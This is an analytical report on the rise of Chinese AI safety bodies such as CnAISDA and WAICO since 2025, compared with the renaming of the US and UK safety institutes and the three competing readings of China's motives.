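# The growth of Chinese AI safety bodies since 2025, as Western governments moved away from the language of safety

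## Safety institutes and the Western change of course in 2025

Since February 2025, Chinese research institutions and the Chinese government have founded or proposed several bodies that deal with the safety and international governance of artificial intelligence (AI). Over the same period, the United States and the United Kingdom, which had opened the first public AI safety institutes in 2023, renamed them and talked less about safety and more about growth, competition and national security. Observers disagree about whether the Chinese effort is a real attempt to find and reduce dangers in AI systems, a bid for standing and partners abroad, or some of each.

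### What a safety institute does

An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government-backed body that works to reduce risks from AI, often by testing advanced models. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) points out that the institutes differ in focus. Some deal mainly with present harms such as privacy violations, biased systems or child sexual abuse material. Others concentrate on catastrophic risks, which are very large harms such as AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure or the loss of human control over an advanced system. Experts associate these risks mostly with "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

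The British institute is the best documented of the early ones. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it three functions: testing advanced AI systems, doing basic research on safety, and passing information between governments, companies, researchers and the public. The tests were to cover four areas: "dual-use" capabilities, such as help with cyber-crime or with chemical and biological science; harm to society, including bias and damage to trust in institutions; how easily attackers could break a model's safeguards; and abilities that might lead to loss of control, such as deceiving human operators or self-replication.

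The institute was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and had no say over whether a company released a model. It also depended on companies for access. Leading developers had promised early access to its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, and the government hoped they would extend the promise to the institute. But the institute was well funded. The government had put £100 million into the Taskforce and committed to maintaining the 2024–25 level of annual funding for the rest of the decade, as long as the need remained. Singer and colleagues put the institute's resources at £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff, a useful benchmark for any body that claims to be its counterpart.

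The founding paper also defines "AI safety" broadly, as understanding, preventing and mitigating almost any kind of harm from AI, whether deliberate or accidental. It defines "AI security" much more narrowly, as protecting AI systems themselves from attack, theft or leaks.

### Bletchley and the network that followed

The UK and the US announced the first two safety institutes within days of each other, around the time of the AI Safety Summit that the UK held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The Prime Minister announced the British institute on 26 October, as the then technology secretary told a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), and it opened on 2 November. The US announced its institute at the summit on 1 November.

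The US institute sat inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. According to the US Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), the institute would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, give researchers places to test for emerging risks, and work with similar institutes in allied countries. It would also support the duties that President Biden had just assigned to the department in Executive Order 14110, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, a link that became a weakness fourteen months later. In its first year, by the department's own account, the institute gathered a consortium of about 280 members, signed agreements with leading AI companies and tested a new advanced model before its release.

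Britain's invitation to China to attend the Bletchley summit met fierce opposition, but a delegation of Chinese academics led by a vice minister of science and technology took part. China also signed the closing declaration, which acknowledged the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, a group of governments committed to a network of safety institutes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began work in San Francisco that November with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. China was not a member, though individual Chinese experts attended some of the San Francisco meetings.

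Outsiders have not established why China was absent. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), published by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, lists the guesses circulating at the time. Bureaucratic friction may have delayed the creation of a Chinese institute, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and not being invited. Whatever the reason, not having its own institute kept China at least partly outside the formal technical discussions.

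The early concern with catastrophe was also fading before any Western government renamed its safety institute, and the American and British changes of 2025 sped up that shift. Singer and colleagues observe that when France and India announced their counterpart bodies in January 2025, neither discussed the possibility that advanced systems might be hard to control.

### Five changes, January to December 2025

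President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office (National Law Review, *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain*, 2025). Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It told officials to review all government actions taken under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with that policy. The word "safe" appears in the new order only in the title of the old one.

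The text does not mention the safety institute or its budget. But the institute existed partly to carry out duties under an order that was now void, and its founding director resigned soon after the change of president. The only sum that Singer and colleagues link to the US change of course is funding for the international network. The US had committed $11 million to the network, of which $3.8 million was due to come through the US Agency for International Development, which the administration had largely dismantled.

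Vice President JD Vance made the new attitude public at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February. He told the other leaders that he had not come to discuss AI safety, saying "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity", and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future (The Spectator, *Read: JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*). He also suggested that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether it benefits the public or the company. *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (lmmx, 2025), a fuller text posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, includes a concession near the end, where Vance accepted that not all safety concerns disappear but wanted to focus on opportunity for now.

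The speech did not change any institution's name, mandate or funding, but the US also sent a diplomatic signal by not signing a joint statement that more than 60 nations signed, according to Associated Press (2025). The UK did not sign either, but China did. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety, describes the statement as mainly a case for AI development, with safety and trust as conditions for getting the benefits. Signing therefore committed China to very little, which makes the contrast with the US and UK less stark. At a side event at the same summit, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they presented as China's counterpart to the safety institutes.

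On 14 February, three days after Vance spoke, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* tied the new name to risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle also added a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office. The institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. Yet Kyle said its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

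Those assurances are mostly right when compared with the founding paper. Bias had been part of one of the four areas for testing, but Kyle was now leaving it to other programmes in his department. Loss of control remained a concern, although the press release did not mention it. In a letter to the chair of a House of Commons committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that the country should not ignore this. He had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. The new name is odd because, by the government's 2023 definition, an institute for "AI security" would protect AI systems from hackers. Kyle was using the word in a broader sense that included national security and crime.

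The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (3 June 2025) removed the word "safety" from the American institute's name, making it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but the institute's tasks changed less than that sentence suggests. CAISI stays within NIST, helps industry write voluntary standards, makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks". Lutnick's examples of these risks are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but not loss of control. His list of tasks also no longer includes work on authenticating AI-generated content.

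CAISI's added duties concern international rivalry. It is to assess adversaries' AI systems, check them for backdoors and foreign influence, and track international competition. The old institute was to align its work with counterparts in allied countries, whereas CAISI is to guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and help secure US dominance of international AI standards. The institute's purpose therefore changed more than its day-to-day testing. Singer and colleagues, writing that month, saw some reason for cautious optimism in how many core functions remained.

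The international network also changed its name. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Ministers attributed the change to the pace of AI development and the need for a better science of testing. The ten members were the same as a year earlier, again without China. The US had been the network's first chair, and the UK now became coordinator. Like the announcements of the British and American renamings, this one gave no budget, so none of the three shows whether funding for this work rose or fell.

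### One Chinese word for safety and security

The British change from "safety" to "security" could disappear in Chinese, because *anquan* (安全) covers both words. It also appears in the Chinese terms for "national security" and "cybersecurity", as DigiChina explains, and it carries political weight because balancing development against *anquan* is one of Xi Jinping's core messages. The intended sense is clear enough at an international summit on AI safety, but it is often unclear in a domestic plan or regulation.

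China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to carry out *anquan* assessments. A reader who sees this translated as "safety assessments" may picture tests for help with weapons, but Singer and colleagues describe the assessments' main purpose as preventing politically sensitive content. In February 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top body of 24 officials, held a study session that placed AI risks under "public security", along with disaster prevention, food and drug safety, and cybersecurity. Concordia AI takes this as a sign that AI safety is entering national planning, and it may be. But the category is wide enough to include almost any danger to the state or the public, so counting how often *anquan* occurs in Chinese policy reveals little about concern with catastrophic risk. Judging that concern requires checking which harms are mentioned in each document.

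CnAISDA's English and Chinese names put its two aims in opposite orders. In English it is the China AI *Safety and Development* Association, while the Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, translates as "China AI *Development and Safety* Research Network". Singer and colleagues suggest that the founders may have wanted to stress safety to foreigners while keeping development first at home. The English order is better evidence for this than the Chinese, because "development and *anquan*" is a stock phrase in official Chinese. The founders may simply have followed it in the Chinese name, but they departed from it in the English one.

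A document that CnAISDA shared at its Paris launch, which Singer and colleagues reprint in Chinese and English, offers similar evidence. The Chinese text refers to countries' willingness to cooperate on AI "development and safety governance", but the English has only "AI safety and governance". The English also translates the same Chinese phrase, 人工智能安全技术 ("AI *anquan* technology"), as "AI safety technologies" in one proposal and just "AI security" in another. These differences could be tailoring for an audience or just loose translation. Either way, an English version is a poor guide to how much weight the Chinese original gives to safety.

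### The Chinese initiatives by date

The names of the Chinese initiatives are easy to confuse, and two of them differ by one letter. WAIC, the World AI Conference, is an annual event in Shanghai, while WAICO is an intergovernmental organisation based there.

| Initiative | What it is | Date |
|---|---|---|
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | A network of existing Chinese institutions, China's self-described counterpart to the safety institutes | Launch in Paris, February 2025 |
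| Global AI Governance Action Plan (the Action Plan) | A 13-point policy document from the Chinese government | Release in Shanghai, 26 July 2025 |
| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | An intergovernmental body that states can join | Chinese proposal, July 2025; founding agreement, 16 July 2026 |

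## Three readings of what China is building

Observers disagree about China's aims partly because some are looking at a network of research institutions, others at a policy document and others at an intergovernmental organisation. Those who see real work on safety mostly point to CnAISDA and its member laboratories, while those who see a bid for influence mostly point to WAICO and Chinese diplomacy at the United Nations. Singer and colleagues, who wrote the first detailed study of CnAISDA, think it served both purposes from the start.

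### Real safety capacity

The case for taking the Chinese effort at face value has four premises. First, some of China's most respected scientists believe that advanced AI could escape human control or help people kill on a very large scale. Such concern goes back to the late 2010s, before any country had a safety institute to imitate. Second, these scientists advise the government or run important institutions. Third, some of those institutions now test models for catastrophic risks, with methods close to British and American ones. Fourth, China's leaders have begun to call for monitoring and emergency response. If all four are true, China is building the means to find and reduce dangers in AI systems, even if it started late and from a low base.

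The first premise is the easiest to support. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award (the highest prize in computer science), told the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai that people had found a way to create a "new species" far more powerful than themselves. "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said. Because Yao said this at a Chinese conference, the warning is harder to dismiss as meant only for foreigners. He is also a main convener of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings where Chinese and Western experts have issued joint statements on threats to humanity's survival.

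Others have similar records. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who advises the State Council (China's cabinet), signed two of the three statements from those dialogues. He and Yao helped write a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of an "irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Xue also chaired the government advisory body that in 2021 called for AI to remain "always under human control", as Singer and colleagues recount. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and he gave a similar warning to the UN Security Council.

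That last phrase is weaker evidence than Yao's speech. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that "human control" in China effectively means control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A party worried about losing control of information can therefore sign the same text as a scientist worried about losing control of a machine. Yao's talk of elimination is much less ambiguous.

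Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs and CnAISDA's main public advocate, comes closest to holding the capacity reading in full. In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, a *South China Morning Post* article, Fu (2025) calls the new network "equivalent to other countries' AI safety institutes" and says that it has government support. She describes two main levels of Chinese concern about AI safety. The first is current uses of AI in areas such as finance, healthcare and city management, where the government draws on its experience of regulating the internet. The second is future risks, on which she considers leading Chinese scientists "broadly aligned" with their peers abroad. She adds a third level, geopolitical interference, which she blames on American efforts to block China's technological progress.

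Her evidence on future risks is mainly diplomatic. China signed the Bletchley declaration, released a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 that advocated risk testing, and led a UN resolution on helping other countries with AI. She mentions no budget, no tests and no case of a developer changing a model because of a finding. The article is good evidence of how CnAISDA's supporters want others to see it, but it offers little support for the equivalence.

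The testing provides firmer support. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks and an analysis that applied it to Chinese and foreign models. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, noted that the work had moved closer to British and American evaluations in the risks it covered and the methods it used. Clark's company competes with Chinese developers, so he had no obvious reason to flatter them. The laboratory ran its tests with Inspect, software from the UK institute. Chinese scientists had already covered such risks in SALAD-Bench, a set of test questions that includes help with chemical, biological and nuclear threats, cyber-attacks and psychological manipulation.

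The leadership's statements are harder to interpret. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a party meeting that sets economic and social policy for the following five years, called for an AI *anquan* supervision system and listed it near pandemics and cybersecurity. But the official explanation of the decision mentioned employment, privacy and "the norms of international relations", which are not usually considered catastrophic risks. In April 2025 the Politburo held its second study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Xi Jinping was still calling for monitoring and emergency response in July 2026, according to Chatham House. The leaders are probably serious about these proposals, having repeated them for fifteen months, but it is less clear which dangers they want to monitor.

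Singer and colleagues also argue that as domestic models become more capable, the Chinese government gains a selfish reason to know what they can do. Chinese citizens have limited access to foreign AI, so the first system to cause serious trouble inside China is likely to be a Chinese one.

### Diplomatic positioning

Sceptics point out that China wants influence over the rules for AI and wide use of its technology abroad. Many developing countries want cheap models, training and computing infrastructure, and the United States has pulled back from much of the diplomacy it once used to compete for their support. An organisation in Shanghai lets China offer this help while gathering backing for its positions. On this reading, CnAISDA and WAICO are instruments of foreign policy, and safety is one of the subjects a country has to discuss to be taken seriously.

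The fullest version comes from Arindrajit Basu, a researcher at Leiden University, whose *China's Pivot on Global AI* (2026) begins with the history of the internet. For years China exported equipment, such as 5G networks and facial recognition systems, but made little effort to promote its idea of state control online, which few accepted at first. It now does both. Basu calls technology exports and UN diplomacy "two sides of the same coin", because the exports add to China's material power while the diplomacy makes its state-centred approach respectable. He points to a 2024 General Assembly resolution that China sponsored, and to a "Group of Friends" of eighty countries and UN entities that China chairs with Zambia. He expected WAICO to work in a similar way, with members reaching a preliminary consensus there and then coordinating their positions at the UN.

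Several think tanks have reached similar conclusions since WAICO's founding. The Israeli institute INSS (2026) sees the organisation as part of China's established pattern of creating international institutions that it leads. Chatham House describes the strategy as an effort to "woo the countries of the Global South" and use their influence to help set international rules, and says it would fail without good Chinese models to offer. *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) is a collection of short comments from CEIAS, a Slovak think tank on Asia. In it, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues that WAICO could matter without replacing any existing body, because institutions gain influence by bringing officials together, training them and setting technical standards. Members that grow used to Chinese approaches in WAICO can then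 promote them in more influential forums.

The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* similarly argues that WAICO could shape how countries use AI without formal authority over them, although the absence of any G7 or EU country makes it very tempting for the West to dismiss the organisation as theatre. Most people who hold the positioning reading take the effort very seriously, but they doubt that it has much to do with catastrophic risk.

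In the United States the argument is often commercial. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that the spread of Chinese regulatory standards would bring Beijing political and reputational rewards, lower barriers for Chinese companies that export models, and raise costs for American ones. An unnamed US official called WAICO "an initiative designed by China to advance a competing vision for AI" in a Reuters report, carried by The Jerusalem Post, on a draft State Department letter that would tell 35 governments to choose between China's framework and an American one. In Europe, *Beijing offers countries of the Global South an alternative*, by Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service, describes WAICO as a way to turn access to Chinese AI into long-term influence.

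These official statements warrant some caution because Washington is recruiting for a rival coalition and Kyiv is at war with one of WAICO's founding members. Neither cites evidence from inside the Chinese government, and the think tanks also infer China's aims from its public conduct. That method is reasonable, but it works better for WAICO, whose conduct so far consists of diplomacy, than for a Shanghai laboratory that publishes test results. Basu, Chatham House and the CEIAS contributors do not discuss CnAISDA.

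China's official position is that WAICO is "a practical action to respond to the calls of the Global South", as Ma (2025) put it in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, a speech on the day of the proposal. He gave the organisation three goals: to connect countries that supply AI with countries that need it, to help developing countries build their own abilities, and to coordinate national strategies, rules and technical standards until a broadly agreed framework emerges. He promised to respect each country's sovereignty and the UN's role as the main channel of AI governance.

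Speaking as a scholar, Xue Lan has defended the same position. In Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence*, he says China's concern about the digital divide is genuine and that it is far-fetched to see technical help as a chance to impose Chinese values. Another expert in the article expects developing countries to form deeper ties with China as they adopt its models and standards, and compares the effort to a new phase of the Belt and Road, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad.

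Ma, Basu and Caster disagree less about the facts than their tone suggests. Ma says openly that China will use WAICO to align rules and standards, which is what Basu and Caster worry about. They disagree mainly about whom this will serve, and it could easily serve both sides. Basu accepts that Chinese training offers real opportunities to the countries that receive it. Writing before 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement, he also notes that developing countries use Chinese products without adopting China's political vision wholesale.

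Ma's speech weakens the capacity reading more than the positioning reading. None of his three goals for WAICO concerns dangerous models or how to test them, and he mentions "safety and controllability" only when he turns to the Action Plan. Wu (2025), of Fudan University in Shanghai, offers one of the sharper comments on that plan in *From innovation to deployment*. Wu argues that China's approach could bring AI to more people in poorer countries, but finds that its promises of inclusion "lack operational substance", and reads the plan as a programme for spreading AI as infrastructure.

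The Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute, in China, sees a somewhat larger safety role for WAICO. According to China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, the institute includes among WAICO's functions common rules for classifying the risks of large models, and joint work on deepfakes and cross-border AI attacks. The institute discusses models that could help make biological weapons separately, as a subject on which China and the United States might still cooperate.

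### Worried experts and a state that wanted a seat

Singer and colleagues combine parts of both accounts, drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and party documents. They argue that a small group of experts feared catastrophic risks but could not create a national institution without the state. The leadership put economic growth first and had little reason to fund a tester that might slow Chinese developers. But it wanted to take part in international discussions of frontier AI, and other countries were now sending safety institutes to them. A network of existing institutions, fronted by famous scientists and with no power over companies, gave each side enough of what it wanted.

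The sequence of events fits this fairly well. The British and American institutes, which opened in late 2023, gave the experts a model to copy. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically when Max Tegmark, a US-based physicist and AI researcher, raised the subject of a Chinese institute. The Third Plenum followed in July, and rival groups began to compete for the role. New institutes appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent China's national one. In September, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", the name that CnAISDA took in Chinese five months later. By opting for a network, the government avoided having to choose among the rival groups.

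The study describes CnAISDA as a "passport" to important conversations about AI for the leadership and a platform that gives legitimacy to an "authentic concern" for the experts. Singer and colleagues think the state's support probably comes mainly from its wish to take part in global affairs, but they call the launch a significant victory for people who had long warned about catastrophic risk. AI Frontiers adds that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's powerful economic planning agency, has publicly confirmed the government's backing.

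The *AI Frontiers* article is by the same three researchers, so its agreement with their study is not independent support. It is useful as a follow-up to the study, which had proposed the July 2025 World AI Conference as an early test of whether top leaders would engage with frontier safety and make concrete commitments. After the conference, the researchers reported well-attended panels under CnAISDA's name and a slightly expanded set of company promises, while China's international policy moved further towards spreading AI abroad. They concluded that frontier safety came second to development. They also noted that the Third Plenum had promised something like a supervision system and that CnAISDA was so far "more of an engagement platform".

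This reading still has two weaknesses. The first is that the leadership's motive is inferred from its priorities, and no record of the decision to back CnAISDA is public, whereas the experts have spoken for themselves for years. The second is that "both" can fit almost any evidence. Inaction by the association can be explained by the state's wish for standing, and a worrying result published by a member laboratory by the experts' sincerity. The reading can be tested only if it includes a prediction about where each motive should show. The natural prediction is that China will do well at what experts can manage on their own and badly at what only the state can grant.

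### Why motive does not settle the matter

So far the disagreement is about why China built these bodies, which is a separate question from whether they reduce any danger.

A body that a government sets up to gain standing can still end up doing safety work. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, largely accepts the positioning reading. She sees WAICO mostly as a way to group activities that China already carried out with individual countries, and she expects it to bring China more partners and steady support for its positions at the UN. But she also cites studies that found some leading Chinese models more vulnerable than comparable Western ones to "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. She argues that if WAICO encouraged stricter testing, it could make AI safer as the use of Chinese models grows. This would not require a change of motive, since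 a government that wants others to depend on its models has a reason to reassure them.

Something similar could happen with CnAISDA. An association that represents China among foreign scientists needs people those scientists respect, and its success gives these people a stronger voice at home. Singer and colleagues expect most of CnAISDA's effect to come through the greater influence of its member institutions and experts rather than from its own work.

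Sincere concern does not guarantee results either. Yao's fear of elimination does not give him access to unreleased models. Even the well-funded British institute could not block a release, and a group of worried scientists with fewer resources could publish warnings for a decade without changing anything.

Fu's defence of open-source AI is a small example of the same separation. At the Paris event, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had reservations about open models because bad actors can misuse them. Fu replied that openness helps people find and fix vulnerabilities sooner, and that she was more worried about the opacity of some large companies' models. Her argument suits Chinese diplomacy and Chinese companies, most of which favour open development, but it may also be correct. Whether openness makes a given model safer depends on what the model can do and who uses it, not on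 Fu's reasons for making the argument.

Motive matters for predicting what a government will do when safety requires sacrifices. A government that mainly wants international standing has good reason to fund things foreigners can see, such as declarations, conferences and the occasional published evaluation. It has much less reason to delay a leading Chinese model over a private warning, since few people abroad would know. Safety work that requires sacrifices and gets little attention is therefore the best evidence of both motive and effect.

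### Five measures of safety capacity

*Staff and money* means the people, funds and computing power that an institution can devote to finding dangers in AI systems. Resources that its members already had count only if they are now used for additional or different work. CnAISDA appears to have no budget or staff of its own, so as a separate body it falls far short of the British benchmark.

*Technical skill* is the ability to design and run tests that would reveal a dangerous capability if a model had it. A test that only checks whether a model gives politically acceptable answers does not count, however sophisticated it is. Outsiders also need enough detail to judge the work. Singer and colleagues found the quality and nature of some Chinese evaluations unclear, which does not mean the evaluations were poor.

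*Access to models before release* determines whether a finding can still prevent harm. This matters more in China than in the United States because leading Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, the numerical values that control how a model behaves. Developers cannot recall weights that others have downloaded, so an evaluator who first gets such a model on the day of its release can warn the public but cannot stop people from obtaining it.

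*Independence* is the freedom to choose what to test and to publish results that developers or officials dislike. Few safety institutes have much independence from government, since most are part of one, so independence from developers is the fairer standard for comparison. Both kinds are in question in China. University presidents are generally party officials, and some of CnAISDA's members, such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, help to develop AI as well as test it.

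*Power to have findings acted on* covers anything that makes a developer fix, delay or withdraw a model because of a test. It could be a law, a binding commitment or an official who listens. The Chinese state can clearly intervene. Chatham House cites reports that government agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download their models. It is uncertain whether a safety finding, rather than a worry about national advantage, would ever prompt the state to intervene.

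The holders of the three readings have not made predictions on these measures, but their premises imply different ones.

| Measure | Real capacity | Positioning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and money | New posts and funds for testing, which grow over time | Funds for conferences, offices and training abroad, with little for testing | Little at CnAISDA itself, but growing safety teams inside member institutions |
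| Technical skill | Regular tests for catastrophic risks, in enough detail for outsiders to check | Enough to take part in meetings, with few or vague test reports | Strong work at a few institutions and little elsewhere |
| Access before release | Routine access to the most capable Chinese models | No access, or a few showpiece arrangements | Informal access through personal ties, with no general duty on developers |
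| Independence | Published criticism of leading Chinese models | Findings that support official positions | Frank technical findings, but caution about government policy |
| Power to have findings acted on | Developers fix or delay models because of tests | No visible effect on Chinese developers | Advice reaches officials, who act when it does not threaten growth |

Technical skill is the least useful of the five for telling the readings apart, since even a purely diplomatic body needs some competent scientists. Access, and the power to have findings acted on, are much more useful, because only developers or the state can grant them and neither gains much prestige abroad by doing so. They are also the hardest to observe. A Chinese laboratory that quietly persuaded a company to delay a model might leave no public trace, so a lack of known cases is weaker evidence than a lack of staff or published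 tests. A low score on power would not by itself distinguish China from the West, since the British institute would score low on it too.

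## What the China AI Safety and Development Association is and can do

CnAISDA is a shared name under which eight Chinese research institutions deal with safety institutes abroad. Several of them test advanced models, but the association itself does not.

### From rival bids to a launch in Paris

The competition to become China's safety institute began in the summer of 2024, and Zeng Yi entered it early. In June, Chinese panellists at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) welcomed the idea of a national institute, and Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" the same month. A Shanghai group opened in July, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), which Zeng leads, opened in September. Singer and colleagues describe Beijing-AISI as working like a safety institute for the city.

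In September, the same month as Zeng's slide at the United Nations, a website was using the Chinese name that CnAISDA later took. It did not identify any person or organisation behind it, and may have been another bid for the role or an early version of the official body. DigiChina reports that in late October and early November, Chinese and foreign experts in Beijing were still saying that China had not announced its institute.

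CnAISDA surfaced in early February 2025, a few days before the Paris summit. Its website was only in English and had many dead links. It listed ten experts without their roles and named no director. Neither Beijing-AISI nor the Shanghai group was a member, although the website later listed Zeng himself among the association's leaders, through his post at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

The launch took place on 11 February, the day of Vance's speech. The organisers' account, the Institute for AI International Governance's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), claims more than 60 experts, over 150 registrations and an online audience above 140,000. Xue Lan, who heads the institute at Tsinghua University, chaired the event and said CnAISDA would represent the Chinese side in talks with other countries' safety institutes. He also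 tied its purpose to China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, and the account does not mention him raising any need to test models in China.

The speakers had different interests. Max Tegmark wanted powerful systems to pass safety standards before deployment, as drugs and nuclear plants must. Duncan Cass-Beggs, of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, argued that preventing a loss of control depends on coordination among the few countries with frontier technology. He thought a global network of safety institutes would be key, which supported the association's hope of dealing with such institutes. Hu Guodong directs a laboratory at China's industry ministry that has AI system evaluation in its name, but he talked about uses of AI in farming, business, consumption and healthcare.

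Singer and colleagues give the event's title as "Promoting International Cooperation on AI Safety and Inclusive Development", whereas the organisers give its theme as "Progress in AI Technology and Its Application". The organisers put "Development" before "Safety" in CnAISDA's English name in their headline, but reversed the order in their last paragraph. This weakens the argument that CnAISDA's founders chose the English word order to impress foreigners, since they had apparently not settled on one.

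Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy whose author attended several side events in Paris, described CnAISDA as a loose network without a secretariat or executive body, and questioned whether it would matter unless it acquired an agenda, authority and resources. The author expected CnAISDA mainly to represent China in dialogue abroad and thought it unlikely to test models in the short term.

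### Eight institutions and no single winner

The members are prestigious universities, government-backed research centres and bodies that belong to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT).

| Founding institution | What it brings |
|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | The association's address and telephone number, and most of its best-known experts |
| Peking University | Academic prestige, with no distinct role in the published accounts of the association's events |
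| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Zeng Yi, with his research on AI safety and his links to the UN |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Safety tests, and a meeting place for AI developers and researchers in the capital |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Tests of Chinese and foreign models for catastrophic risks |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Help in organising the Paris launch |
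| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Model tests, technical standards, policy advice and close contact with companies |
| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Links to industry and experience of running industry associations |

Tsinghua is the association's centre. Andrew Yao, who leads Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and its new College of AI, brings scientific authority and political favour, including a public letter of praise from Xi Jinping. Graduates of his undergraduate programme, the Yao Class, go on to some of China's leading AI start-ups. Those ties could help the association, which has no formal power over companies. Xue Lan brings access to the State Council and many foreign contacts. Besides his institute, he runs the Schwarzman Scholars master's programme, where about 80 percent of students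 come from outside China.

Fu Ying's contribution is diplomatic, as her centre at Tsinghua has long held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security. She had announced the association to English-speaking readers, but its website did not mention her in June 2025, according to Singer and colleagues. Two other leaders come from institutions that do technical work. Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Wei Kai works at CAICT.

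CCID is the odd member because it has little connection to AI safety. It sits under MIIT, coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association, and offers testing services to the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, as it seems to do for industry associations, or that it may be there to argue for development and balance the members who worry about safety. The second explanation would fit an association with both aims in its name, but there is little evidence for either.

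Because the association is a network, the government did not have to choose one institution as the national institute. CAICT had experience with standards and companies, the Shanghai laboratory had technical skill, Tsinghua had famous figures, and BAAI brought together much of the technical work in Beijing. Choosing any one of them would have given it a claim to future testing powers and funds, and given the others less reason to cooperate. The network lets all of them gain standing abroad while keeping their separate identities and work at home. It also leaves the government free to give testing powers later to one of them, or to none.

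Canada, France and India had spread the work of a safety institute over several existing organisations before China did. The Chinese government still made some choices among the contenders, since it left out the two newest.

Geopolitechs offers a less flattering explanation, that the network reflects a lack of unified leadership on AI safety and a government that had not decided what it wanted. The two explanations are compatible, since the government may have wished to avoid picking a winner because it was undecided. Either way, nobody in particular is responsible. If a dangerous Chinese model appeared, each of the eight members could reasonably assume that testing it was another's job.

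### The founding initiative

The initiative that CnAISDA shared at its Paris launch contains six proposals. It begins by proposing that the UN be the central platform for consultation on global governance, and that national safety institutes organise dialogue on common risks and share good practice. The founders also want the international community to track the most advanced systems and be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models".

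The Chinese text uses 分发 (*fenfa*), which means distribution, where the English has "proliferation". Taken literally, the Chinese word would cover publishing a dangerous model's weights. That fits poorly with Fu's defence of open models at the same summit, unless the founders believe that no open model is yet dangerous enough to matter. The initiative does not specify who would decide whether a model is that dangerous.

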